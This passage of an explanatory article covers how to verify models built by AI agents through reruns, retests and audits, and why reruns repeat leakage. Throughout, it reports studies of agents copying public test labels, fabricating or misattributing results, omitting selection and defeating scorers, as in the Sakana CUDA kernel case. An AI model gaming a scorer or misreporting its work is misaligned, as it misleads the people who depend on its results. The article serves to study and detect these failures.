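# Rerunning and retesting machine-learning models built by AI agents

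## The claim an agent makes about its model, and how it can be wrong

An AI agent is a large language model that can use tools to read files, write and run programs, and check the results before choosing its next step. People now give agents ordinary machine-learning work. The agent receives a table of past cases and a goal, writes a program that learns from those cases to predict some outcome, and returns a model and a score for how well the model predicts. Someone then has to decide whether to believe the score, often without having read any of the code.

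There are two main ways to check an agent's claim about its model without taking the agent's word for it, and they test different things. A checker can rerun the agent's code from scratch, or score the finished model on data the agent never had.

### One run from start to finish

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of small prediction tasks with a fairly typical routine. The agent starts in a folder that holds a training table, a public test table, instructions, a solution file to edit and a scoring program that it may not change. It edits the solution file, runs the scorer, and records the score and a short description of the attempt in an experiment log. If the score improved, it keeps the edit; otherwise it goes back to the previous version. It keeps trying new edits until the time budget runs out, then receives a final prompt to write a short summary of the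 approach it settled on.

On each lap, the agent sees a public score, which it can optimise because the score is visible during the work. The instructions forbid using the correct answers in the public table except through the scorer, but those answers are in the same folder, in plain text.

Whoever ordered the work receives an artifact, a reported score and usually a transcript. The artifact can be training code, trained weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), a file of predictions, or several of these. The transcript records the agent's messages, its commands and their outputs. The contents of the artifact limit which checks are possible later, since a checker who receives only a file of predictions has no code or model to run.

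### Data splits and scores

A model can do very well on the cases it trained on simply by memorising them, so practitioners split their data into three parts. They fit the model on training data and compare versions on validation data to decide, for example, which columns to use or how long to train. They save the test data for the version they finally choose, and ideally score that version on it only once. A dataset's role depends on how it is used, whatever the file is called. The public table in BAITBENCH is named test.csv, but an agent that scores its model against it after every edit and keeps the edits that improve the score is using it as validation data.

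A check that does not depend on the agent needs test examples that the agent could not access. Private held-out data are examples that someone sets aside in advance, usually from the same collection as the training data, and keeps from the agent. Fresh data are collected or written after the agent has built the model, or come from a time or place that supplied none of the model's data.

A model's public score can be much higher than its score on hidden data. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) split 1,000 census records into 600 for training, 200 for a public evaluation file that included the correct answers (the labels), and 200 that the agent never saw. After each round, a user message reported the public score and asked for a better one. In all ten runs, five with GPT-5.4 and five with Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on the public file reached 100%, while average accuracy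 on the hidden records stayed near 81%. The agents had written programs that used the public labels as a shortcut.

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right, and it is easy to misread. Suppose a water utility wants to predict which of its pipes will burst next year, and 2% usually do. A program that answers "no burst" for every pipe would be about 98% accurate but would identify none of the pipes that burst. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, give the same warning about accuracy when one outcome is much more common than the other.

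AUC (area under the curve) avoids that problem by measuring the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Two pipes that burst and three that did not form six pairs of one burst and one unburst pipe. If the model ranks the burst pipe higher in five of them, the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

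When the target is a quantity, such as the hours a repair will take, the usual metric is RMSE, root mean squared error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction for case $i$, $y_i$ is the true value and $n$ is the number of cases. A lower RMSE is better. Squaring gives large errors more weight. For example, four predictions that are off by 1, 1, 1 and 5 hours have an average error of 2 hours and an RMSE of about 2.6 hours.

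### Four claims in one number

Suppose the agent tells the utility that its burst model has an AUC of 0.80. "This model scores X" sounds like a single claim, but anyone who acts on it relies on four:

1. The code produces X.
2. X predicts performance on new cases.
3. X is not the luckiest of many tries.
4. The agent built the model within the rules.

Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

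The code an agent hands over may not be the code that produced its model. For example, the agent delivers trained weights with an older version of the training program that lacks the soil-type columns. The weights score 0.80 on both old and new pipes, but when the utility reruns the program to retrain the model, it gets 0.74. That is a clerical error, but agents also fabricate results. *MLR-Bench* (2025) found that the coding agent Claude Code reported results based on synthesized or placeholder data in 8 of 10 research tasks, and that the behaviour persisted under explicit instructions not to fabricate. The agents tested were from early 2025, so the rate is probably out of date. Having the code does not rule out fabrication, because plausible code can accompany a number that no run produced. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that 83% of the systems it covered release code,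 but only 38% release random seeds (the starting values that make a run repeatable) and execution traces.

An agent's code can be correct even when its prediction about new cases is wrong. The utility's table has a column for crew visits during the year, which crews mostly fill in after a burst. The agent is allowed to use every column, trains one model, and gets an AUC of 0.80, which the code reproduces exactly. Next January the column is empty for every pipe, and the AUC falls to 0.62. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a similar published case, a study that predicted high blood pressure from inputs that included the use of blood-pressure drugs.

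One kind of luck comes from training, which usually involves random numbers, so some seeds produce better models than others. Suppose the agent trains a model with 200 seeds, keeps the best, and reports its score of 0.80 without mentioning the other 199. Those weights may also score 0.80 on new pipes, and rerunning the code with that seed will reproduce them. But the method typically gives 0.76, and the utility should expect that score when it retrains with a new seed. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026), one configuration had an error of 0.000661 in the original search, lower than in any of ten later retrainings. A second configuration from the same search had an original error close to its later average, so the result of a selected configuration is not always better than retraining typically gives.

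The other kind of luck is in the test cases, and it also makes the claim about new cases wrong. On 200 test cases, the score of a model whose true accuracy is 81% has a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. The best of twenty equally good models would then score about 86% on average if their errors were independent, and somewhat less in practice, since similar models make similar mistakes. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) found this kind of selection in two open-source systems that automate research. The step that chose which experiments to report had access to test results, and it favoured strong test scores even where training or validation results were weak.

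The claim can also be wrong because the agent broke the rules. The utility forbade training on individual customers' complaint records, perhaps for privacy reasons, and the agent trained on them anyway. The score is still correct, since the code gives 0.80 on the first try and the model scores 0.80 again the following year, when new complaints are on file. Such breaches can also raise a model's score. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) found that fewer than one in twenty of 584 agent runs on a flight-delay task broke the data rules, and that those runs had the highest scores.

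### The kinds of error

Leakage is information in training or evaluation that would not be available in real use and that inflates the score. The crew-visits column is one example. Human researchers have produced plenty of others: Kapoor and Narayanan collected reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, with errors that affected 329 papers. Prasad and colleagues planted a version of it on purpose. In one of their tasks each row belongs to an entity, such as a user or a device, and the target is

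$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ holds the row's features, $\beta$ the weights that a model can honestly learn, and $b_e$ an offset peculiar to entity $e$ that has nothing to do with the features. The same entities appear in the training table and the public test table. An agent can therefore average an entity's known targets and pick up the offset for free. In the hidden test data every entity is new, and the trick yields nothing.

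Contamination is the form of leakage in which the training data contains test items or close copies of them. For a language model, this includes the pretraining data, the text on which a developer trained the base model before any agent worked on it. In a second BAITBENCH task, the training table contains near-duplicates of each public test row, including the targets. Contamination is always specific to a test set, so an agent that trains on the public labels contaminates its public score but not a private score on other rows.

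Adaptive overfitting occurs when an agent scores many versions of a model on one test set, keeps the winners, and gradually fits that set's peculiarities. It can happen even if no test row enters the training data. Prasad and colleagues isolate the effect with a table of random features and coin-flip labels, on which no legitimate method can beat 50% in the long run. A public score well above that can come only from fitting those specific labels, either by reading them, which is not adaptive overfitting, or by repeated scoring, which is.

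In Chen and colleagues' larger benchmark, of 34 tasks, their language-model judge marked 1,107 rounds of work as exploiting the public labels. In 52.6% of these rounds, the agent copied the labels into its predictions, the crudest form of leakage. In 47.0% it trained on the labels, which contaminates the public score, and in 9.6% it tuned the model's settings on the evaluation file, which is how adaptive overfitting happens. Some rounds involved more than one of these shortcuts.

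An agent commits a rule violation when it breaks a constraint it was given on its method, whether or not this makes the model worse. Unlike leakage, a rule violation depends on the instructions. Prasad and colleagues ran their tasks under two prompts, a plain one and another that added a warning against leakage, duplication and entity overlap. Averaging the targets of each entity in the training table is leakage under both prompts, but it breaks a stated rule only under the prompt with the warning.

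An agent misreports its work when what it writes doesn't match what it did, though the model itself may still be good. The agent may invent a number, but *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that misattributing a real one was more common. The study labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 agent-written papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One paper reported 0.1000 as a model's result, but that value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match is a configuration setting. Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor test, and it accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not claim that the numbers with no source were fabricated, since an agent may compute a value and never save it.

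An agent can also mislead by leaving things out. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe an earlier evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. An agent may also misread its own log. In the records that *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined, only 16% of the experiments that agents took for improvements in a training-speed task had beaten the run's best result so far. In a chip-design task, the figure was 29%. Later experiments built on 91% of the supposed improvements in the training-speed task.

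### The checks

In a re-execution, or rerun, the checker runs the agent's own code again, in an environment the checker controls, to see whether it produces the reported result. In a reimplementation, the checker writes new code from the agent's description of its method and compares the result. A retest scores the finished model on data that was not used to build or choose it, either private held-out data or fresh data. In a transcript review, a person or a language model reads the record of the run to judge how the agent obtained its result. In a code audit, the checker traces how the delivered code uses data and labels, independently of what the agent said. For the burst model, the checker would follow the crew-visits column from the table into the training step.

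## Re-execution: running the agent's code again from scratch

The utility that ordered the burst model wants to know whether the agent's work produces the reported AUC of 0.80. Depending on what the agent handed over, the utility can start from the predictions, the trained weights, the training code, or only the description of the method.

### Four grades of rerun

Rescoring the predictions takes the least work. The utility matches the agent's file of predicted burst risks to its own record of which pipes burst, and computes the AUC itself. If it gets 0.80, the agent reported the correct AUC for this file. The utility still doesn't know where the predictions came from, and an agent that could read the answers might have copied them in. According to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), AIRS-Bench, a benchmark for research agents, scores prediction files against labels that the agents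 cannot see, which prevents this copying.

To re-evaluate the weights, the utility loads the trained model, feeds it the pipe data and scores the new predictions. A match shows that this particular model gets 0.80 on these pipes. It rules out a prediction file that the agent edited by hand or made with a different model. The utility still can't tell which data the agent trained on, or how many other models the agent trained and threw away.

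Retraining is a full rerun, in which the utility uses the code and the raw data to train a new model and then scores it. A match shows that the code and data are enough to produce the result. This is the grade of rerun that exposes an outdated training program, like the one without the soil-type columns that gave 0.74. If the utility plans to use the weights that the agent delivered, it has to evaluate those as well, because they may have come from a different run even if the code works.

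If a reimplementation gives the same result as the agent's code, that is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a bug, because independently written programs rarely contain the same mistake. This works best if whoever writes the new code hasn't looked at the agent's. A different result is much harder to interpret.

None of the four grades changes the data, so a model that benefits from leakage can pass them all.

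Researchers have older words for these distinctions, though they don't use them consistently. In computing, repeatability usually means the same team gets the same result again with the same setup. Reproducibility means another team gets it with the first team's code and data, and replicability means another team gets it with its own code. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between running a paper's code and rewriting it from the paper's text. Other fields reserve replicability for studies that collect new data, which is closer to a retest. An agent that runs its own script twice and gets 0.80 both times has shown repeatability, but it hasn't provided independent evidence for that score.

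Having the code makes a study much easier to reproduce. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016, spending at most 40 hours on each. They fully or partly reproduced six of seven studies when they had both code and data, but five of 15 when they had the data and had to write the code themselves. The sample is small and the studies are old work by human researchers, but the gap suggests that a checker should ask an agent for its code before asking for a better description.

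### The rerun, step by step

Suppose the utility decides to retrain the burst model. A careful rerun goes roughly like this:

1. Build a clean container, an isolated software environment that the checker sets up from a recipe and can delete afterwards. Copy in the delivered code and nothing else from the agent's working folder. Leave the output folder empty, or the script may find old results and return them as new.
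2. Install pinned software, meaning the exact version of every package that the agent used, including the packages that other packages bring with them.
3. Restore the data from the checker's own copy and verify its hash. A hash, or digest, is a short string computed from a file's contents, and changing a single value in the file changes the string. The agent's copy of the data may have lost rows or gained columns during the work.
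4. Cut the network connection, so that the code can't download a ready-made model, extra data or the answers.
5. Run the command on record, and save everything it prints.
6. Score the resulting model with the checker's own scoring program, and ignore any score that the agent's code prints.
7. Compare the new score with the reported one.

The fourth step can backfire. *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026), which covers agents in the Earth sciences, describes agents that responded to a failed download by filling variables named like model output with random numbers. In a container without a network, code with a fallback like that would run to the end and return a meaningless number. The project now bans synthetic fallbacks and requires a tool that can't reach its real source to return an explicit failure that names what is missing. The same rule would be sensible in any agent's instructions.

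To compare a rerun with the original result, Gundersen and colleagues sort outcomes into identical, consistent and failed. A consistent outcome has different numbers but supports the same conclusion. Kim and colleagues instead accept any result within 5% of the reference value. For an AUC of 0.80, that means anything from 0.76 to 0.84. If an agent reported only its best-scoring seed, the method's typical score could still fall within that range. The right margin depends on how much the score varies between seeds and on the size of the test set.

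A second agent can do much of the setup and debugging for the checker. *RECLAIM* (2026) reports that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rerun the published code of scientific papers. A fixed program should still do the scoring and the comparison, because otherwise the checker would again be relying on a score reported by an agent.

### The reproducibility record

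Most of these steps need information that someone has to save while the agent is working. An audit needs at least the following on record:

- The commit, an identifier that a version-control system gives to one exact state of the code. Without it, the checker may rerun a later version than the one behind the reported score.
- Digests of every data file and of the delivered weights.
- The environment, with exact package versions and the type of hardware.
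- The random seeds.
- A log of all runs, including the ones that crashed or that the agent discarded.

Data digests are probably the most underrated of these. Gundersen and colleagues found that successful reproduction was associated with better data documentation but not with better code documentation. In five cases, the dataset named in a paper didn't match the version online.

Saving the record can take little work. For a challenge to reproduce conference papers, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* instructs agents to run each experiment through a logging command. The command saves the exact instruction, the scripts, the output, the duration and the exit code, a number that shows whether the program finished normally. It also lists the path, size and type of each file that the run created or changed. Adding a digest of each file would reveal whether an agent had later swapped a weights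 file for another of the same size, which these details wouldn't show.

Many research agents come with code but without seeds or execution traces. A checker who has the code and the data can still retrain with several new seeds and see whether the reported score falls within the range of the new scores, so *Autonomous Research Agents* goes too far in concluding that independent re-execution is impossible even in principle. The checker can't repeat the exact run, though, and needs a log of all runs to find out how many other seeds the agent tried. The system that launches the runs should therefore write the log, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it.

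### Errors that a rerun exposes

Agents have made up results after failing to get real ones. *MLR-Bench* examined the execution logs of one agent with invalid results and found that the agent had failed to run the experiment and had generated simulated results instead. Human reviewers who mainly read the finished papers caught some made-up results because the numbers were implausible. One reviewer objected to a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have been near 0.5. A language-model judge that could also inspect the code and logs caught more.

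Whether a rerun catches a fabricated score depends on whether the fabrication is in the agent's report or its code. If the agent typed 0.80 into its report and no code produces that value, retraining will expose it. But if the agent wrote a script that generates believable scores from random numbers, rerunning it with the same seed will print 0.80 again. The checker has to score an actual model or actual predictions to discover that the number was made up.

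Current agents seem to fabricate less than those of early 2025, but they still often misreport their work. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gave nine agents fifteen open scientific problems each and had a language model check the resulting papers for integrity. Six of the agents failed on all fifteen papers, while the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which was also the judge, failed on four. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as Astra had, so the absolute rates mean little. The types of failure are more informative. Papers almost never failed the criteria for hard-coded values and similar cheating, and most failures came from a mismatch between the write-up and the work.

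**Results left over from an earlier version.** An agent may change its code after recording a score and never update the score, which then describes a run of the old code. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that looks for such errors without rerunning anything. It searches the agent's result files for each reported number, compares the words around the number in the paper with the label in the file, and checks whether nearby decoy values would fit equally well. In one paper, it matched an entropy of 0.8749 to an entry of 0.87487 with the right label.

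Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified. But they could trace more than half of the numbers it failed to certify, so a failure is a reason to look further but not evidence of an error. The program also can't check whether the delivered code still produces the number in the file. Retraining in a clean container can check this, because the old result files aren't there.

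In *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) asked three coding agents for 100 software projects each, explicitly requesting everything needed to run them. They then tried every project on a freshly reset machine with only the packages the agent had listed. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran as delivered. The rate was 89.2% for projects in Python, the usual language for machine learning. Missing packages caused only a minority of the failures. Most came from mistakes such as wrong file paths and uninitialised variables.

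The projects typically listed about three packages but loaded 37 on average when they ran. Some gap is expected, because installing one package automatically installs the others it depends on. But dozens of unlisted packages can change version between the agent's run and the checker's, so the checker needs a record of the whole environment. The agents in that study date from 2025, but *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026), a larger study of 1,000 project instances, again found a wide difference between the packages that agents declared and those that their programs used.

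**Altered or defeated scorers.** The best-known case is the "AI CUDA Engineer", which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system used language models to rewrite common machine-learning operations as CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Although this claim was about speed rather than predictive accuracy, it resembles a claim about an agent-built model because in both cases an automated system improves its own score on a test that someone else wrote.

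Sakana had already caught the system cheating once before the announcement, by reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run, and had thrown out the affected results. It also released more than 17,000 kernels so outsiders could test them, but Gareth Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that they couldn't confirm the speed-ups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user with finding the fault after examining some of the kernels. The system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory. In a number of cases this let it skip the check that a kernel's output was correct, so a kernel could be very fast without computing the right answer. By 24 February Sakana had admitted the problem and apologised.

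Rerunning Sakana's kernels with Sakana's own evaluation code would probably have reproduced both the exploit and the false speed-ups. The outsiders had to examine the kernels and the test. Using a separate scorer protects a checker against exploits that target the agent's copy, but not against a weakness that both scorers share.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana's revised paper, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) show the effect such weaknesses can have. They found kernels with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times that passed the checks of KernelBench, a standard public benchmark. Their new system averaged a speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, which dropped to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. These averages describe a later system, so they don't directly correct the original claim of 10 to 100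 times, but they are far below it.

**Substituted models.** An agent might describe one model in its report but give the score of another. So far this risk is more hypothetical than documented. The utility's agent could write code that trains a small model on the pipe data, then download a larger model trained by another organisation and report that model's score. If the agent delivered the downloaded model, re-evaluating its weights would confirm 0.80, but retraining without network access would produce the small model and its lower score. If the agent delivered the small model's weights, re-evaluating them would be enough to expose the mismatch.

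### PaperBench and Parameter Golf

OpenAI built a rerun of the agent's code into PaperBench, a benchmark it released in April 2025 to test whether agents can replicate machine-learning research. According to The Decoder's *LLMs struggle to match human researchers in paper replication test*, each agent received one of 20 conference papers and had to reimplement it without access to the original code. It also had to supply a script called reproduce.sh that runs every experiment automatically. PaperBench executes the submission in a separate reproduction step before a language model grades it against a detailed list of criteria, more than 8,300 in total.

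The best agent in the initial tests, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21%, while PhD students reached 41.4% after 48 hours. The models tested are long out of date, but the design still makes sense because it gives the agent a reason to deliver code that runs without help. OpenAI also offers a cheaper variant that assesses the code without executing it, but a grader can easily overlook faults that way. In Kim and colleagues' experiments with agents of the same period, 69.4% of the agents' first attempts at the missing code crashed.

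In 2026 OpenAI used reruns to verify results in an open contest, Parameter Golf. Participants had at most ten minutes on eight H100 processors to train a language model that predicts web text as well as possible. The weights and training code together had to fit in 16 megabytes. The contest drew more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks, and the vast majority of participants mentioned using coding agents.

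The contest's documentation, OpenAI's *record submissions*, required each entry for the record table to include the training script, the training log, a description and a file of details about the submission. It warned that OpenAI would not automatically verify every submission, but would check the top entries over time and might disqualify any result it couldn't reproduce. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* later reported that the company had independently reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard and confirmed that each was a record when its author submitted it. It doesn't report how many times OpenAI reran each entry or how closely the scores matched.

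The contest rules made rerunning the submissions feasible. Each rerun needed 80 processor-minutes of training (ten minutes on eight processors), and the size limit kept the submissions small. Few organisations could retrain every model an agent builds if each took a week to train.

Some submissions broke the guidelines and got unusually strong scores, and other participants' agents then copied the invalid ideas and built on them. Rerunning an invalid submission still reproduces its score, so OpenAI also needed people to review the methods. When hundreds of submissions arrived in a day, it used a bot based on its coding agent Codex to flag the ones that a person should read.

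### Why a failed reimplementation is ambiguous

When someone writes new code from a description and gets a different number, the mismatch alone doesn't show why. There are at least three possible explanations: the original result may be wrong, the description may leave something out, or the new code may contain a mistake.

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, ran into this problem when they had AI agents reproduce published astronomy studies. Their main case was a 2022 paper about old, metal-poor stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The agents confirmed every time the paper's central finding that these stars concentrate towards the Galactic centre, but they could not match its numbers. The paper's selection rule gave them nearly 30,000 stars, while the published analysis used around 18,000 to 20,000. The paper put the stars' spatial extent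 at about 2.7 kiloparsecs (roughly 8,800 light years), and the agents got different values.

The team then listed the choices that the paper's description of its method left open. There were three reasonable ways to define the sample of stars and two ways to treat the part of the sky near the Galactic plane. There were also two ways to handle a small known error in parallax, the apparent shift in a star's position that astronomers use to calculate its distance. Together these gave

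$$3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12$$

versions of the analysis. The team fixed all twelve in advance and ran every one, without using the published value to choose among them. All twelve ran successfully, and the results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one came close to the published value, at about 2.70.

A checker who had tried only one of the other eleven versions would have reported a failed reproduction, although the published number could be obtained from the data. Blaming the paper alone would also have been unfair, because its text gave the parallax correction that the matching version needed, 0.02 milliarcseconds. The agents had read it but did not realise that it affected the later calculation until they compared the twelve results.

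The one match doesn't prove much either, because twelve results spread over that range are quite likely to include one near any value in the middle. A checker who tries variants until one matches will "reproduce" many results, including some wrong ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that matching a published number does not show that the agents reconstructed the reasoning behind it.

The team also examined thirteen astronomy papers from *Nature* and judged that eleven contained at least one ambiguity that kept a reader from following a single path to the reported result. These judgements are partly a matter of interpretation, as the team acknowledges, and don't mean that the papers are wrong. The team's own preprint has a similar gap, with placeholders where the model names, seeds and number of runs should be.

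Kim and colleagues took four papers that other researchers had already replicated, removed functions from the published code, and asked agents to rewrite them from the text. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 36.5% of the tasks with one function missing and 9.6% with two missing. With five missing, most of the models they tested passed almost none. The failures reflected the limits of the agents, not problems with the papers' descriptions or results. Current models would presumably do better, but anyone who uses an agent to reimplement code for a check still has to allow for the agent's mistakes.

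If the utility reimplements the burst model from the agent's description and gets 0.71, it should ask for the agent's code and run that before drawing any conclusion. If the code doesn't reproduce the reported 0.80 either, that score is in doubt. If the code does give 0.80, the utility can compare the two programs stage by stage, checking the number of pipes left after cleaning, then the columns, then the predictions. The first stage where they differ will usually show whether the description omitted a step or one of the programs has a bug.

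## Why a faithful rerun repeats data leakage and contamination

A model that predicts bursts using the crew-visits column can score an AUC of 0.80 in every grade of rerun and still drop to 0.62 the following January. Rerunning the code more carefully makes no difference, because the code works as written.

### The argument, premise by premise

Write the reported score as a function:

$$S = f(c, D, s)$$

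Here $c$ is the code, including the scoring program, $D$ is the data, including any pretrained model that the code loads, and $s$ is the random seed. Let $R$ be the score that the same model would get in real use. If leakage inflates the reported score, $S - R$ is positive. The argument that a rerun can't detect this has four premises:

1. Code, data and seed determine the score.
2. A faithful rerun keeps all three the same.
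3. Leakage is a mismatch between the data, as the code uses them, and the conditions of real use.
4. A rerun doesn't vary how the data relate to those conditions.

The rerun therefore gives $S$ again, so $S - R$ is as large as before, and the checker still hasn't measured $R$.

Code, data and seed almost entirely determine the score. Package versions and hardware also affect it, and a neural network trained twice on the same graphics processor can come out slightly different. These differences don't remove a leak. A new seed usually doesn't either, since the crew-visits column reveals the bursts under any seed. The exception is a seed that also decides which rows become test data. If the agent has tuned its settings to one split, changing that seed will probably lower the score, but only because it changes the test data.

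A careful checker restores the data from a separate copy that the agent couldn't edit. A rerun from this copy catches leaks that the agent put into its data files by hand. For example, if the agent pasted answers from the public test file into its training table, the restored table won't contain them and the score will drop. The rerun misses leaks that were already in the data when the agent received it, and leaks that the delivered code creates again on every run. Using a trusted scoring program doesn't solve this, because it stops an agent from tampering with the score but not from training on test data, as Atinafu and Cohen showed in *RewardHackingAgents* (2026).

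The premise that leakage depends on real use carries most of the argument. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LeakBench*, make it precise for hospital records. They give every column $j$ a label:

$$A_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } t_j \le t_{\text{pred}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $t_j$ is the time at which the value becomes available and $t_{\text{pred}}$ is the time of the prediction. A column with $A_j = 0$ leaks. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will die during their stay. A blood test from hour 20 is a legitimate input if doctors will use the prediction 24 hours after admission, but it leaks if they will use it at admission. The code, the data and the score are identical in both cases, so nothing that a rerun prints can tell them apart.

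Some leaks are easier to recognise because the reader doesn't need to know much about how the model will be used. An example is a program that rescales its columns with averages that include the test rows. The reader still has to look at the program, because this leak can't be detected from the score alone.

Kapoor and Narayanan reach the same conclusion through their definition of reproducibility. They consider computational reproducibility, getting the same results from the same code and data, too narrow a standard because even code with an outright bug would meet it. They call a finding reproducible only if the code and data are available and the analysis is correct. By that definition, the burst model is irreproducible even though its score is 0.80 every time. This is partly a dispute about a word, but the word matters if a manager takes "reproduced" in a report to mean that the model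 works.

### Where the leak can be

Leakage was widespread in research long before agents wrote the code. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) counted 294 affected papers, while its preprint counted 329 in the same number of fields. Kapoor and Narayanan's running list, last updated in May 2024, has 648 papers in 30 fields. The totals depend on the counting method. For example, the preprint included all 62 papers from one radiology review, while the running list includes 16. The totals also don't give a rate of leakage, since the list collects reviews that had already found errors. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their total as a lower bound, partly because most of those reviews examined only the papers, not the code.

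The published version sorts leakage into eight types under three headings: poor separation of training and test data, features the model shouldn't have, and test data from the wrong population. When agents build the model, leakage through the base model and through the settings in the final script also becomes important.

An agent may preprocess the whole table before splitting off the test rows, for example by filling in missing values with column averages or keeping only the columns that correlate best with the outcome. Both steps let the test rows influence the model.

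Oversampling before the split, or copying rare cases so that the model trains on more of them, is a particularly damaging form of leakage. Suppose the utility's agent copies each burst until there are ten of it, then puts a random fifth of the table into the test set. For any burst in the test set, the chance that the other nine copies all landed there too is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million. Almost every burst in the test set therefore has an identical copy in the training data. A rerun repeats the copying before the split, so it gets the same excellent score.

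**The same person or device can appear in both the training and test sets.** Saeb and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, explain this with a made-up study that records four people ten times each. Two are healthy, and one always walks at 1.0 metres per second and the other at 0.4. The other two have Parkinson's disease and always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If the test set consists of randomly chosen recordings, a model can recognise each person by their speed and diagnose everyone correctly. If it consists of people the model hasn't seen, accuracy is roughly 50%. Saeb and colleagues reviewed 62 papers that used repeated measurements for diagnosis and found that 28 had split their data by recording.

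**Near-duplicates.** Rows can also match without a shared name or identifier. In BAITBENCH's near-duplicate task, Prasad and colleagues generate five rows from each of many prototypes, four for training and one for the public test. The five rows have identical targets, and their features differ only by random noise with a standard deviation of 0.015, compared with about 1 for the features themselves. Real datasets also contain overlaps, including exact duplicates. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that in one task from bAbI, a collection of reasoning puzzles for language models, 23.2% of the test samples were also in the training set.

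The crew-visits column was recorded after the outcome, and some current agents will use such columns if nobody tells them when the prediction has to be made. In the main experiment by Bao and colleagues, agents predicted deaths in hospital from synthetic admission records that included the length of stay and the procedures performed. Agents based on GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash chose at least one leaking column in ten out of ten runs when the instructions asked only for the highest AUC, and in none of ten when the instructions told them to predict at admission and use no later information. In a smaller test run through a chat window, an agent based on Claude Fable 5.1 avoided the leak under both instructions.

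These samples are small and come mostly from one synthetic task. But Bao and colleagues also tried a simple program, with no language model, that keeps adding whichever column most improves the validation score. It chose the leaking columns too, so selecting columns to raise the score is enough to produce this leak without any intention to cheat.

A checker can't rely on a suspiciously high AUC to reveal the leak. On real records from 430,731 hospital admissions, the leaking columns raised AUC by only 0.07 but raised AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, by 0.38. AUPRC depends heavily on what share of the patients flagged by the model die, which makes it more informative when only 2% of all patients die.

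**Test items in a base model's pretraining.** An agent that builds on a pretrained language model inherits any contamination from that model's training data. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) shows that contamination can, but doesn't always, turn a failure into a success. DeepSeek-Coder, a coding model, failed two benchmark problems, then solved only one of them after further training on data that included both.

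A checker who fully retrains the model still starts from the same base model, so the contamination from its pretraining data remains. Leading developers usually keep that data secret, which prevents checkers from searching it for test items, as *SrDetection* (2026) points out. *SrDetection* therefore compares how a model handles original code and rewritten versions with the same meaning, since a model that memorised the original should handle it better. Leakage varies widely between benchmarks. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025) found an average rate of 4.8% across Python benchmarks, but detected none in many of them and far higher rates in a few.

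A script can contain settings that an agent chose using the test answers. Suppose the utility's agent tries 500 risk thresholds against the public test answers, finds that 0.37 works best, and writes `threshold = 0.37` into the final script. The script never opens the test answers, and rerunning it reuses the threshold without repeating the search that produced it.

Exploits that aren't directly visible in the submitted code seem to be common in BAITBENCH's coin-flip task. In 41 runs, two language-model judges agreed that the agent had exploited the public labels, and in all 41 they had to find their evidence in the record of the run.

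Test data can also come from the wrong population, for example when the test cases are easier than those the model will be used on. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study on predicting autism that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. They put forecasting models tested on data older than some of their training data in the same category. A rerun uses the same test rows, so it repeats the mistake.

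### A worked example from BAITBENCH

BAITBENCH's entity-overlap task is simple enough to calculate what each kind of check would find. Each target is the sum of a part that the features predict, an offset that belongs to the entity, and noise. Take an offset with a standard deviation of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and suppose that the agent has learned the predictable part perfectly. An honest model can't know the offset, so its error consists of the offset and the noise:

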